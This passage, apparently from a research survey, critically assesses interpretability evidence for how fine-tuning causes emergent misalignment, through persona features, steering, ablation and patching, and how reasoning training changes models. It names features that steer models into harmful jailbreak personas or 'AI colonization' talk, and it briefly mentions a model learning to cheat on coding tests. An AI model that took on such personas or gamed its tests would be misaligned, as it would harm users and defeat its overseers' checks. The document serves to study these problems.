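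Other results in the same paper fit less well. Steering with #10 produced illegal recommendations but no increase in factual errors, and no fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviour matched the mix produced by steering with any single feature. When 5% of the training answers were bad, #10 rose substantially but the misalignment score stayed at zero. The same happened when GPT-4o learned to cheat on coding tests. Wang and colleagues see the rise as a useful early warning, and it may be, but a rise in #10, at least one of that size, is not sufficient for misalignment.

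### Four open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models, using medical, legal and security advice that was subtly harmful. With Zᵢ for the average activation of feature i on 44 prompts chosen to bring out misalignment, the activation shift is

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(trained on bad advice) − Zᵢ(trained on good advice)

The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, and those trained on good advice at most 0.4%. From the 200 features at either end of each ranking, the researchers chose candidates by reading the labels. They looked for jailbreaks, manipulation, harmful content and sarcasm among the features that had risen, and for refusal, safety and empathy among those that had fallen. They then steered the good-advice models with 126 candidates:

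| Model | Candidates | Caused misalignment | Rate with top feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last two columns use the highest rates in the paper's detailed results. Only the two Gemma models have features with higher rates than fine-tuning. The paper's summary table gives lower fine-tuning rates for Llama and Qwen, which makes Llama's top feature also appear stronger than fine-tuning.

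A fifth of the candidates caused misalignment, but some did so at rates as low as 4.4%, and only nine of the 126 reached 15%. The 62.1% rate came from a Gemma 3 feature labelled "harmful jailbreak persona", which closely resembles GPT-4o's #10. Three of Llama's four successful features and one of Qwen's had already appeared in a study by Arditi and Chen. Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries for those models, so the overlap is not fully independent confirmation. Delta-Crosscoder, which uses a different kind of dictionary, has also recovered misalignment features.

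The comparison with random features is more convincing. Vetter and colleagues drew 50 features per model from the same pool of strongly shifted features and steered with them. In the three models with published averages, the random features reached a mean best rate of 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the candidates. The researchers tried extra strengths on promising candidates, which gave the candidates a small advantage, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The labels therefore carried information about behaviour beyond the size of the shift. The comparison can't show whether training used the features that the labels picked out.

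### Shift, induction and suppression

If fine-tuning worked mainly by raising a few persona features, one might expect the features that rose most to be the most powerful, and the ones that cause misalignment to be the ones whose removal cures it. Neither holds in these data. The table shows some of the features that caused misalignment, with their ranks and the effect of negative steering for the models trained on bad legal advice:

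| Feature | Rank by shift | Rate when raised in good-advice model | Rate in bad-advice model, before and after lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, harmful jailbreak persona | 87 | 62.1% | 25.4% → 16.3% |
| Gemma 3, AI colonization briefing | 142 | 4.4% | 25.4% → 8.8% |
| Gemma 2, megalomaniacal declarations | 174 | 35.9% | 16.7% → 0.4% |
| Gemma 2, prescriptive gender morality | 32 | 35.0% | 16.7% → 14.6% |
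| Gemma 2, sarcastic praise | 4 | 10.4% | 16.7% → 6.7% |
| Llama, abusive control language | 5 | 20.8% | 23.8% → 10.8% |
| Qwen, Machiavellian strategist | 107 | 16.3% | 21.3% → 17.9% |
| Qwen, exaggerated sarcastic praise | 5 | 10.4% | 21.3% → 5.0% |

In Gemma 2, the feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that shifted most in all three fields, yet it caused less than a third as much misalignment as the feature that ranked 174th by shift. Similarly, of the 30 features that rose most in GPT-4o, only #10 is among the ten most powerful.

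The correlation is missing partly because of how the candidates were selected. Every candidate came from the top 200 of some ranking, out of at least 131,000 features, so all of them had large shifts. A correlation that exists across the whole dictionary can disappear within such a narrow range. But explanations of fine-tuning list features from this same range, where a feature's rank does not predict whether it can change behaviour.

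The last two columns are harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona caused 14 times as much misalignment as the feature about AI colonization, but lowering it reduced the model's misalignment less than lowering the colonization feature did. Two Gemma 2 features caused equal misalignment, but lowering one nearly eliminated the model's misalignment while lowering the other hardly reduced it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that lowering a feature works best when it causes the same kind of misalignment as the model already shows. That is plausible, and it implies that some of the most powerful features are not the ones that make these models misaligned.

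Raising features that training had suppressed reduced misalignment as well as lowering persona features did. In Llama's medical model, raising a feature for the assistant's claims about its own role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, raising a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. Because changing any of so many features can reduce misalignment, success with one of them is weak evidence that training produced the misalignment through that feature.

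### Texts that raise the features but do not misalign the model

Vetter and colleagues also asked whether training on the human-written text that most activates these features would cause misalignment. They ran a million web documents through the dictionaries and, for each of 23 features, collected the 1,000 documents that activated it most. These included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and mocking political commentary. Training a model on a feature's documents raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of these the rise put the feature among the top 200.

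However, the models did not become coherently misaligned. Those trained on the raw documents often produced text that looked like web pages. For three of the features, the researchers therefore rewrote documents as pairs of prompts and answers, cleaning up the text but keeping its content and tone. Among the models trained on these pairs, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

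New pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents only as a starting point had a much stronger effect. They produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8% with 5% incoherence, even when the documents came from a search based on another model's feature. Pairs written from random documents also had some effect, but the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with documents that activated the features. Evidently, both the content and the form of the training data matter.

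This is a problem for the simplest version of the persona account, on which raising the feature should be enough. One possible defense is that the rise was too small, since 13 of the 21 features that rose stayed outside the top 200. Another is that the feature may have to apply to the assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and a text about a villain doesn't make that connection. The usual activation shift can't test this idea because an average activation doesn't show whose words the feature describes.

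Wang and colleagues' experiments with human data are easier to reconcile with the persona account, which predicts little misalignment when fine-tuning doesn't turn up the persona feature. They trained GPT-4o on human-written code with security flaws and on incorrect mathematical answers, among other datasets. Feature #10 was barely active afterwards, and misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the models remained coherent.

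### What a steering result can establish

Steering is good evidence of what training did only if its strength is comparable to the change that training made. Wang and colleagues give steering strengths relative to the length of the activation but shifts in units of feature activation, so the two can't be compared directly. They could be compared in Vetter and colleagues' method, where the steering strength and the shift both multiply the same direction. The jailbreak persona's 62.1% required adding 5,200 times its direction at every token, but the paper's list of successful features ranks the shifts without giving their sizes. If training had raised the feature by an average of 260, for example, steering would have added 20 times as much.

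Steering produced 62.1% misalignment, while fine-tuning the same model produced at most 35.0%. The steered model is therefore in a different state from any of the fine-tuned ones, and we can't tell from this result how much misalignment the smaller change made by fine-tuning would cause.

Guo and colleagues found that the effect of a large steering edit can't safely be scaled down in proportion to estimate the effect of a smaller one. They predicted the effect of steering by multiplying the size of the edit by the output's gradient along the feature's direction. The prediction was nearly exact for small edits, and it almost always had the right sign for edits about as large as a feature's highest natural activation. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases.

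Their work also suggests why the size of a feature's shift can be a poor guide to its effect. In Gemma 2 9B, they switched off the feature that an activation-based score ranked first for naming a country's language, using a sentence about Turkey. The probability of "Turkish" hardly changed. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example afterwards, but the pattern held more broadly. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the activation-based score three times and the coefficients of a linear fit once.

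For fine-tuning, the same reasoning suggests ranking features by an estimated contribution:

contributionᵢ ≈ Δᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of some score for harmful answers. Consider a sarcasm feature that rises by 4 and adds 0.1 to the score per unit, and a villain feature that rises by 0.5 and adds 0.6 per unit. The first contributes 0.4 and the second 0.3. A ranking by shift would put sarcasm far ahead, while a steering test at equal strengths would make the villain look six times as important. Both would misjudge two features that contribute about equally. The estimate holds only for small changes, so the next step would be to add the measured changes to the base model, as Yu and colleagues did for their warm-up. Neither study of persona features ran this test.

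Negative steering has a similar weakness as a test of necessity. If a feature's activation is 0.5, subtracting 5 times its direction pushes the activation well past zero, where the model may behave well for reasons unrelated to what training did. Ablation avoids this by removing only the feature's existing activation.

Nadaf tested the dictionary-free persona directions described earlier both by adding them and by removing them, and the two tests gave different pictures of their importance. Adding them to the original Qwen model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, compared with 27.7% for the fine-tuned model, while a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. But removing them from the fine-tuned model while it was answering reduced its misalignment by only 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%). A set of directions can therefore produce more misalignment than fine-tuning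 does and still account for only about a third of the fine-tuned model's misalignment. Nadaf allows that the rest may arise through other routes or may persist because the removal was too weak.

Partial effects like this may be common. In *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026), GPT-2 Small still chose correctly between two names on 98% of prompts after ablation of 15 features that responded selectively to particular names. The more selective features tended to have weaker effects.

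### Misleading patches

Patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another, avoids the problem of arbitrary strength because the copied values occur naturally, but it has a different weakness. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) analyzed the problem behind the earlier counterexample with directions u and v. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore equals the input, and the signal travels through the third value.

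Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of a run on 5, as it would if the direction represented the input, but the patch changes the output through the second hidden value, which is zero on every normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. An automated search produced a direction that seemed to encode the order of two names, but the direction was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They expect such cases mainly inside MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output, and think the residual stream is less prone to them. This is somewhat reassuring about persona features, because researchers steer those in the residual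 stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of a direction that the next layer's weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal. The test reduces it to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what is left gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation.

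The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the misleading direction does better on the test than the correct one. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they say makes the discrepancy worse. In this example, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because both patches then give exactly 5 and both directions pass. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish a used route from an unused one in this network.

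In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the directions found in MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. They take this to mean that the search failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the model's preference moved, which can detect changes too small to alter the answer.

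Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Wu and colleagues want to know what structure a network contains, including routes that only an intervention activates, whereas someone explaining fine-tuning wants to know which routes the fine-tuned model uses. Jailbreaks and villains' speeches activate the toxic persona, so it isn't dormant in general. But steering doesn't show whether it has much effect when a misaligned model answers an innocent question.

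### Accounts without a dictionary

Soligo and colleagues (2025) explained emergent misalignment without a dictionary. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its harmful answers and subtracted the average over its harmless ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from models trained on other kinds of bad advice made them less misaligned. Nadaf found similar convergence in three published models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The models' activations had moved in similar directions, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

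These results are consistent with the persona account that different kinds of bad advice have a common effect inside the model, and they don't depend on how one dictionary divides up the activations. They are weaker evidence about what that effect is, because a direction defined as the difference between harmful and harmless answers may include tone and subject matter as well as character. The name "persona" fits Nadaf's directions better, because the text was identical and only the supposed speaker changed. About 82% of what those directions had in common across four fields lay outside a comparable set of directions for writing style.

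Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the shift. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three small Qwen models trained on the same three kinds of advice. For each model, they copied the heads' outputs into the original model one at a time and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the activation in the harmful direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

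They then restored the original model's outputs for the top five heads while each fine-tuned model was writing:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is a better test of necessity than negative steering because it undoes only the change that training made in those heads. It removed about three quarters of the misalignment in two models and two fifths in the third without making answers less coherent, but the evidence comes from only nine prompts. A head's output can also change because its input has changed, so the result doesn't prove that training altered these heads' own weights. The finding is compatible with the persona account, since the heads might strengthen a persona feature, but no one has checked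 whether they do.

Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the rise in toxic features differently from Wang and colleagues. They attribute it to superposition geometry: models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary, training data are most likely to cause emergent misalignment when they activate features that lie close to toxic ones. Suppose a feature for careless medical advice has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a feature for toxic speech, and both have length 1. Strengthening the first by 10 then also moves the activation by 3 along the second. This follows from the overlap alone and doesn't require any inference about the kind of character that gives careless advice.

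Wang and colleagues' loss experiment is consistent with both accounts. Adding the toxic direction lowered the loss on bad advice, as expected if a toxic character makes such advice more likely. But because the similarity is 0.3, adding it also moves the activation towards careless medical advice, which would lower the loss too.

Comparing insecure code with the same code offered for teaching is a more promising test, because a persona account predicts that the speaker's apparent intention will matter. In Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on insecure code favoured harmful answers more than the first step on the educational version, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. After training, the models given insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those given the educational version. This is the reverse of the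 original finding in GPT-4o.

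## Reasoning training: two accounts of what it changed

Reasoning training is fine-tuning that makes a model better at multi-step problems, usually by getting it to write out a long solution before it answers. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning or distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

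Two studies give different feature-level accounts of what reasoning training changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for formatting. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines a distilled model and reports that most of the changes concerned ordinary language, mathematics and code, while a small group of features controlled the habit of writing "wait". The studies differ in their models and training, and also in what they explain. Du and colleagues describe how activations changed, while Hu and colleagues describe how the computation that produces them changed.

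### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics problems and saved a copy every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints from step 0 to step 600. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, pools activations from all the checkpoints, trains one sparse autoencoder on the pool, and then applies that autoencoder, unchanged, to every checkpoint. Feature 500 is therefore the same feature at every checkpoint, which would not be true if each checkpoint had its own autoencoder. The main autoencoder has 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time, and covers layer 27 of 28.

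They call a feature's activation shift between the first checkpoint and the last its drift:

driftᵢ = āᵢ(T) − āᵢ(0)

where āᵢ(t) is the feature's average activation at checkpoint t. Pooling has an advantage over the frozen base-model dictionary in Chopra's study, because the dictionary can learn directions that only the later checkpoints use. Du and colleagues also announce a synthetic benchmark for detecting new features, but the paper reports no results from it.

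About ten features account for most of the drift. The features that rose respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. Those that fell respond to connecting text and to the objects and units in the problem. Du and colleagues summarise this as a shift from content to formatting, but the feature that rose most in the main run responds to arithmetic operators, which could just as well be called content.

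The drift was largest near the output. The biggest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. (Elsewhere the paper gives drifts of up to 0.47 for the main run and doesn't explain the difference.) Across four reinforcement-learning algorithms, the features' drifts had an average rank correlation of 0.42. For two of the algorithms, the lists of suppressed features overlapped more (0.61) than the lists of amplified features (0.28), although the formatting account rests mainly on the amplified ones.

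The dictionary has two limitations. It fails to reproduce 52 to 54% of the variance in activations at this layer. Du and colleagues also trained it on activations at the last token of the prompt but labelled its features using tokens from the model's answers, where a feature may respond to something different.

### What steering recovered

The reward in this experiment required a correct answer inside a special wrapper, either a pair of answer tags or a LaTeX box. Du and colleagues therefore scored answers in three ways. Strict accuracy requires both the right answer and the wrapper, lenient accuracy requires only the right answer, and the tag rate is the share of responses with a wrapper, right or wrong. They then added the directions of the amplified features to the original model's activations at layer 27, all with the same strength α:

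| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At the best strength, steering raised strict accuracy to 0.192, slightly above the trained model's 0.175, mostly because the model used the wrapper far more often. Lenient accuracy moved much less. Steering in random directions did not produce the same peak. In one printed example, a problem about DVDs, the original model correctly gets 7 but leaves out the wrapper, while the trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and includes it.

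The abstract says that steering recovers "around 80%" of the performance gain, but the paper never derives this number. In the table, steering recovers 114% of the gain in strict accuracy (0.142 from steering against 0.125 from training) and 115% of the gain in tag rate. The ratio for lenient accuracy is about 175%, but it means little because both gains are tiny. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 120 problems, so by the lenient measure training added about four correct answers and steering about seven. The safest reading is that steering matched this training run on strict accuracy, within a wide margin of error.

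Steering did not match a longer training run. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps without letting the learning rate decay, strict accuracy rose to 0.408, the tag rate rose to 0.983, and lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Steering had closed about 40% of that larger gap in strict accuracy.

The result of the short run is largely predictable from the reward. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate. If the original model had used the wrapper every time without improving at mathematics, its strict accuracy would have risen from 0.050 to 0.275, whereas solving every problem at its original tag rate of 0.092 would have raised it only to 0.092. Learning the wrapper was therefore a much quicker way to earn reward, just as learning style was a quick way to lower the loss in preference tuning. About 86% of the total rise in amplified features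 came in the first 50 steps.

We also can't tell whether the steering matched the size of the change that training made, because the paper doesn't give the scale s by which activations are divided before the dictionary is applied. The steering formula adds the directions to the undivided activation, so a strength of 10 changes a feature by 10/s. If s were 20, the change would be 0.5, close to the largest drift in the main run, but if s were 1, it would be about 20 times that drift.

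### Steering next to the output

The vector is added at layer 27 of 28, so at most one layer processes it. The model then multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit), and turns the scores into probabilities. A vector added this late mostly changes which tokens the model is likely to output. Suppose the only options at the end of a solution are the opening answer tag, with a score of 1, and a full stop, with a score of 3. The tag has a probability of 12%. A vector that adds 3 to the tag's score raises this to 73%, whether or not the solution is right.

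Such a vector can still improve accuracy, because each word the model generates becomes part of its input. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added at one layer. The vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. Its main effect was to make answers begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt for the original model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and closed much less of the gap.

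One word can't contain a method for solving problems, so the original Qwen model must already have been able to solve many more problems than its score suggested. That supports Du and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing ability. But full training may not work by favouring "To". Sinii and colleagues also compared how vectors trained at different layers changed the final activation. Vectors at earlier layers changed it in similar ways, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but the last-layer vector's effect had a similarity of only about 0.21 to theirs. A last-layer vector can therefore produce much of the same improvement in a different way.

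The location of the drift is weak evidence for the same reason. Any change that makes the model write more answer tags must reach the last layer to affect the output, even if training altered only weights in layer 5. A successful steering experiment at the last layer shows that the shifted features are enough to change the answer format, but it can't show where the change began or what else the model computes before that layer.

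### Arithmetic features that could not be pasted in

Du and colleagues did find features that contributed to correct answers. They selected a set of features, R, that were active in the original model's rare correct solutions, distinguished hard mathematics from trivial prompts, were more active after training when measured on several test sets, and were prominent late in solutions. Ablating R in the trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500, a harder set. It had almost no effect on general knowledge or logic puzzles. Ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

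A second control, ablating a set of formatting features, also changed accuracy by no more than 0.008, but it provides limited information because lenient accuracy ignores format. More importantly, Du and colleagues do not report how ablating R affects the original model, before reasoning training. If R is needed for any arithmetic, the original model's accuracy would fall too, and the result would show how the model calculates rather than what training changed.

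Injecting R into the original model comes closer to testing the change, and it mostly failed to reproduce the effect of training. Adding the directions uniformly did not work. Holding the features at a fixed activation worked better, but it raised accuracy by at most 0.06, compared with about 0.34 for reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues observed that R stays active throughout the trained model's solutions but fades in the original's, and they infer that reasoning depends on a state the model has to maintain as it works. This is plausible, and a constant activation imitates such a state poorly. Much of the gain may instead lie outside R, perhaps in the half of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Adding the measured change token by token, as Yu and colleagues did for their warm-up, would help distinguish these explanations.

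The other evidence for elicitation is behavioural. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it, and gave the original model 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29 at least once. On GSM8K as a whole, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 it reached after training. On MATH-500, though, examples raised accuracy only from 0.360 to 0.452, while training raised it to 0.614. So on these harder problems, a few examples produced less than half the gain that training did.

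### Modelling the change in computation

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token separately. A transcoder normally predicts an MLP's output from its input, but Hu and colleagues use one to predict only the difference between two MLPs. Their transcoder adapter T sits beside the base model's MLP and adds its output to the stream:

T(x) = D max(Ex + a, 0) + b

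h′ = h + Attn₁(h)

next h = h′ + MLP₀(h′) + T(h′)

A perfect adapter would satisfy T(x) = MLP₁(x) − MLP₀(x) for every input x, where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the base and fine-tuned models. When an adapter feature is active, the two MLPs respond differently to that input, and the feature's direction shows approximately how. This adapter is trained to imitate an existing fine-tuned model, whereas the feature adapter in preference tuning was trained to lower a preference loss directly, without a fine-tuned model to imitate.

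The main pair of models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from 800,000 responses by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The adapter has 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in all, and everything else stays frozen. Training lowers a sum of five terms:

1. the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the stand-in's;
2. the squared error of the stand-in's activations at every layer, relative to their size;
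3. the KL divergence when the stand-in's activation at some layer passes through the fine-tuned model's remaining layers;
4. the same in reverse, with the fine-tuned model's activation passing through the stand-in's remaining layers;
5. a penalty on active features, weighted by the length of their directions.

Terms 3 and 4, the bridging losses, make it harder for the adapter to reach the right output through internal states that the real model could not use. When Hu and colleagues left out these losses, the squared error stayed very low, but the mixed models' predictions got worse.

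They measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's. The hybrid has the fine-tuned model's attention layers and embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) but the base model's MLPs:

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Adapter, 0.1 features active on average | 13.6% |
| Adapter, 10 features active on average | 9.2% |
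| MLPs trained without a sparsity limit | 8.5% |

The last row is the best result the adapters could be expected to reach, because Hu and colleagues trained them on another model's responses rather than on the data that produced the fine-tuned model. The adapters close 75 to 97% of the gap between the hybrid and that limit with very few active features, whereas dictionaries that reproduce a whole activation typically need 20 to 200.

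The stand-in also writes complete solutions. With an average of 1.4 active features, it reached 55.2% accuracy across four benchmarks and averaged 7,216 tokens per response, while the hybrid reached 29.4% and averaged 1,237 tokens. But 8.3% of the stand-in's responses broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the fine-tuned model's. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, where the adapter's training data matched the target, the stand-in's accuracy was close to that of the real reasoning model.

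### What the adapter features do

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the features by the passages that activated them and the tokens they promoted. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 9% had to do with behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as doubt or checking. They then added each class to a small set of features that the stand-in needs to write coherently, and separately removed each class from the full adapter. The entries are changes in average accuracy and in response length:

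| Class | When added | When removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +3.1 points, +2,729 tokens | −2.9 points, −4,422 tokens |
| Technical | +1.3 points, +283 tokens | −1.7 points, −1,186 tokens |
| Language | +2.0 points, +898 tokens | −2.7 points, −2,240 tokens |

From this they conclude that the language and technical features disproportionately affect performance rather than length. This holds for the ratio of the two effects, but the reasoning class had the largest absolute effect on accuracy in both tests, even though it has only about 16,000 features, compared with 65,000 technical and 85,000 language features. The differences in accuracy between classes are also small, given that the benchmarks include sets of only 30 and 40 problems.

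The "added" column starts from the small set of features that keeps the stand-in coherent, and this starting point is more striking than the column itself. Hu and colleagues call these template features, and they are active only at fixed positions in the chat format. These 811 features alone raised accuracy from the hybrid's 29.4% to 46.5%, which is 17.1 of the 25.8 points that the full adapter adds, or about two thirds. Part of this gain must be simple repair, because nearly a third of the hybrid's responses had broken down. Still, classifying the features by subject would never suggest that a third of one per cent of them had this effect. In chat tuning, too, changing activations at the template markers could restore much of the difference between the models.

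### Carrying the hesitation result over to the real model

Reasoning models often write "wait" and then reconsider. Hu and colleagues studied a case in which the stand-in correctly concludes that the answer is 70 and then predicts "Wait" as the next word. They computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature and input token contributed to that prediction. The main contributors were features that directly promote hesitation words, and these depended on the template features and on the base model's processing of the text. The proposed answer, 70, made no noticeable contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check it. The adapter therefore appears to trigger hesitation without checking the answer, although the base model's MLPs may do some checking.

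To test this, the researchers collected every feature with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens it promotes most. There were 4,812 of these, and with the 811 template features they make up 2.5% of the adapter. The first column shows how often "wait" appeared:

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without both groups | 0.5 |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 |
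| Hybrid plus hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both groups | at least 5.5 |

Features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably do so. It is more informative that neither group had much effect without the other, and that both together also restored about three quarters of the response length. Changing 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Removing both groups cut responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%.

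These results come from the stand-in, which can produce the same behaviour as the fine-tuned model through a different mechanism. Hu and colleagues therefore tested the intervention on the fine-tuned model itself. They built an adapter containing only the 5,623 selected features, multiplied its output by −0.5, and added it to the model's MLPs. Responses became shorter, as they had in the stand-in, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

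Most feature-level explanations of fine-tuning lack this step, and it is good evidence that the adapter found something the real model uses. But the stand-in doesn't match the real model exactly. The fine-tuned MLP equals MLP₀ + S + R′ + error, where S is the output of the selected features and R′ is the output of all the others. Subtracting all of S should give the same result as removing those features from the stand-in, which worked well. In the real model, however, subtracting all of S made the output incoherent, and Hu and colleagues could subtract at most half. The error term, or the difference between the activations in the two models, must therefore be large enough to matter. A general disturbance can also shorten responses, so it would help to know what subtracting an equally strong set of random adapter features does to the real model.

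Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, had examined the same habit through activations. They trained a crosscoder on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, and estimated each feature's effect on the probability of "wait" from its activation and the model's gradient. They then studied the 50 strongest promoters and the 50 strongest suppressors. More of the suppressors than the promoters were specific to the distilled model, though they advise caution because their crosscoder used the penalty that makes shared features look new. Steering with some of the suppressors made the model start over or wrap up its answer. Hu and colleagues searched only for features that promote hesitation, so their account could be correct and still miss the features that suppress it.

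### Why states and changes give different stories

Suppose both models have a feature for doubt with an activation of 2. The next MLP in the base model does not respond to it, while the same MLP in the fine-tuned model adds 1.5 units of "wait" for each unit of doubt. A dictionary of states fitted to the activations before that MLP shows no change. If it is fitted to the activations just after the MLP, it shows that "wait" rose by 3. A dictionary of changes contains a feature that takes doubt as input and outputs "wait".

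Suppose instead that training makes layer 5 write twice as much doubt and leaves all later layers unchanged. A dictionary of changes has one entry, at layer 5, while a dictionary of states can show a shift at layer 5 and every layer after it, because layer 5's output affects the activations in those layers.

The first case has a close parallel in real models. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, averaged activations from about ten tokens before DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B abandoned a line of reasoning, and subtracted the overall average. They did the same with the base model's activations on the same text. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and adding either one made the distilled model backtrack more. Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. The representation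 existed before the reasoning training, which changed how the model uses it. Ward and colleagues add that the direction is active in many other places and sometimes absent when the model backtracks, so it is only part of the mechanism.

Du and colleagues' dictionary would capture such a change only through its downstream effects, and only at the layers and token positions they examined. It also uses most of its capacity to represent what the checkpoints share. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that dictionaries trained on a base model failed to reproduce what fine-tuning had added, and proposed training a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. The whole dictionary would then represent the change, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which surveys such methods, notes that it would still describe activations rather than the altered computation.

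The adapters also miss part of what changed, because they take the fine-tuned attention layers and embeddings as given. Those components alone remove more than a quarter of the base model's disagreement with the fine-tuned model. The hybrid's poor results show that attention and embeddings are not sufficient for reasoning behaviour, but attention may still be important. Hu and colleagues do not report the opposite hybrid, with the base model's attention and the fine-tuned MLPs.

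Separate evidence on attention in this model is mixed. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that joined the problem-solving mechanism only after reasoning training. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, switching off a handful of these heads lowered all four benchmark scores. In the 7-billion-weight model that Hu and colleagues studied, doing so raised the score on one competition set from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of four problems out of 30, and lowered only one of the other three scores.

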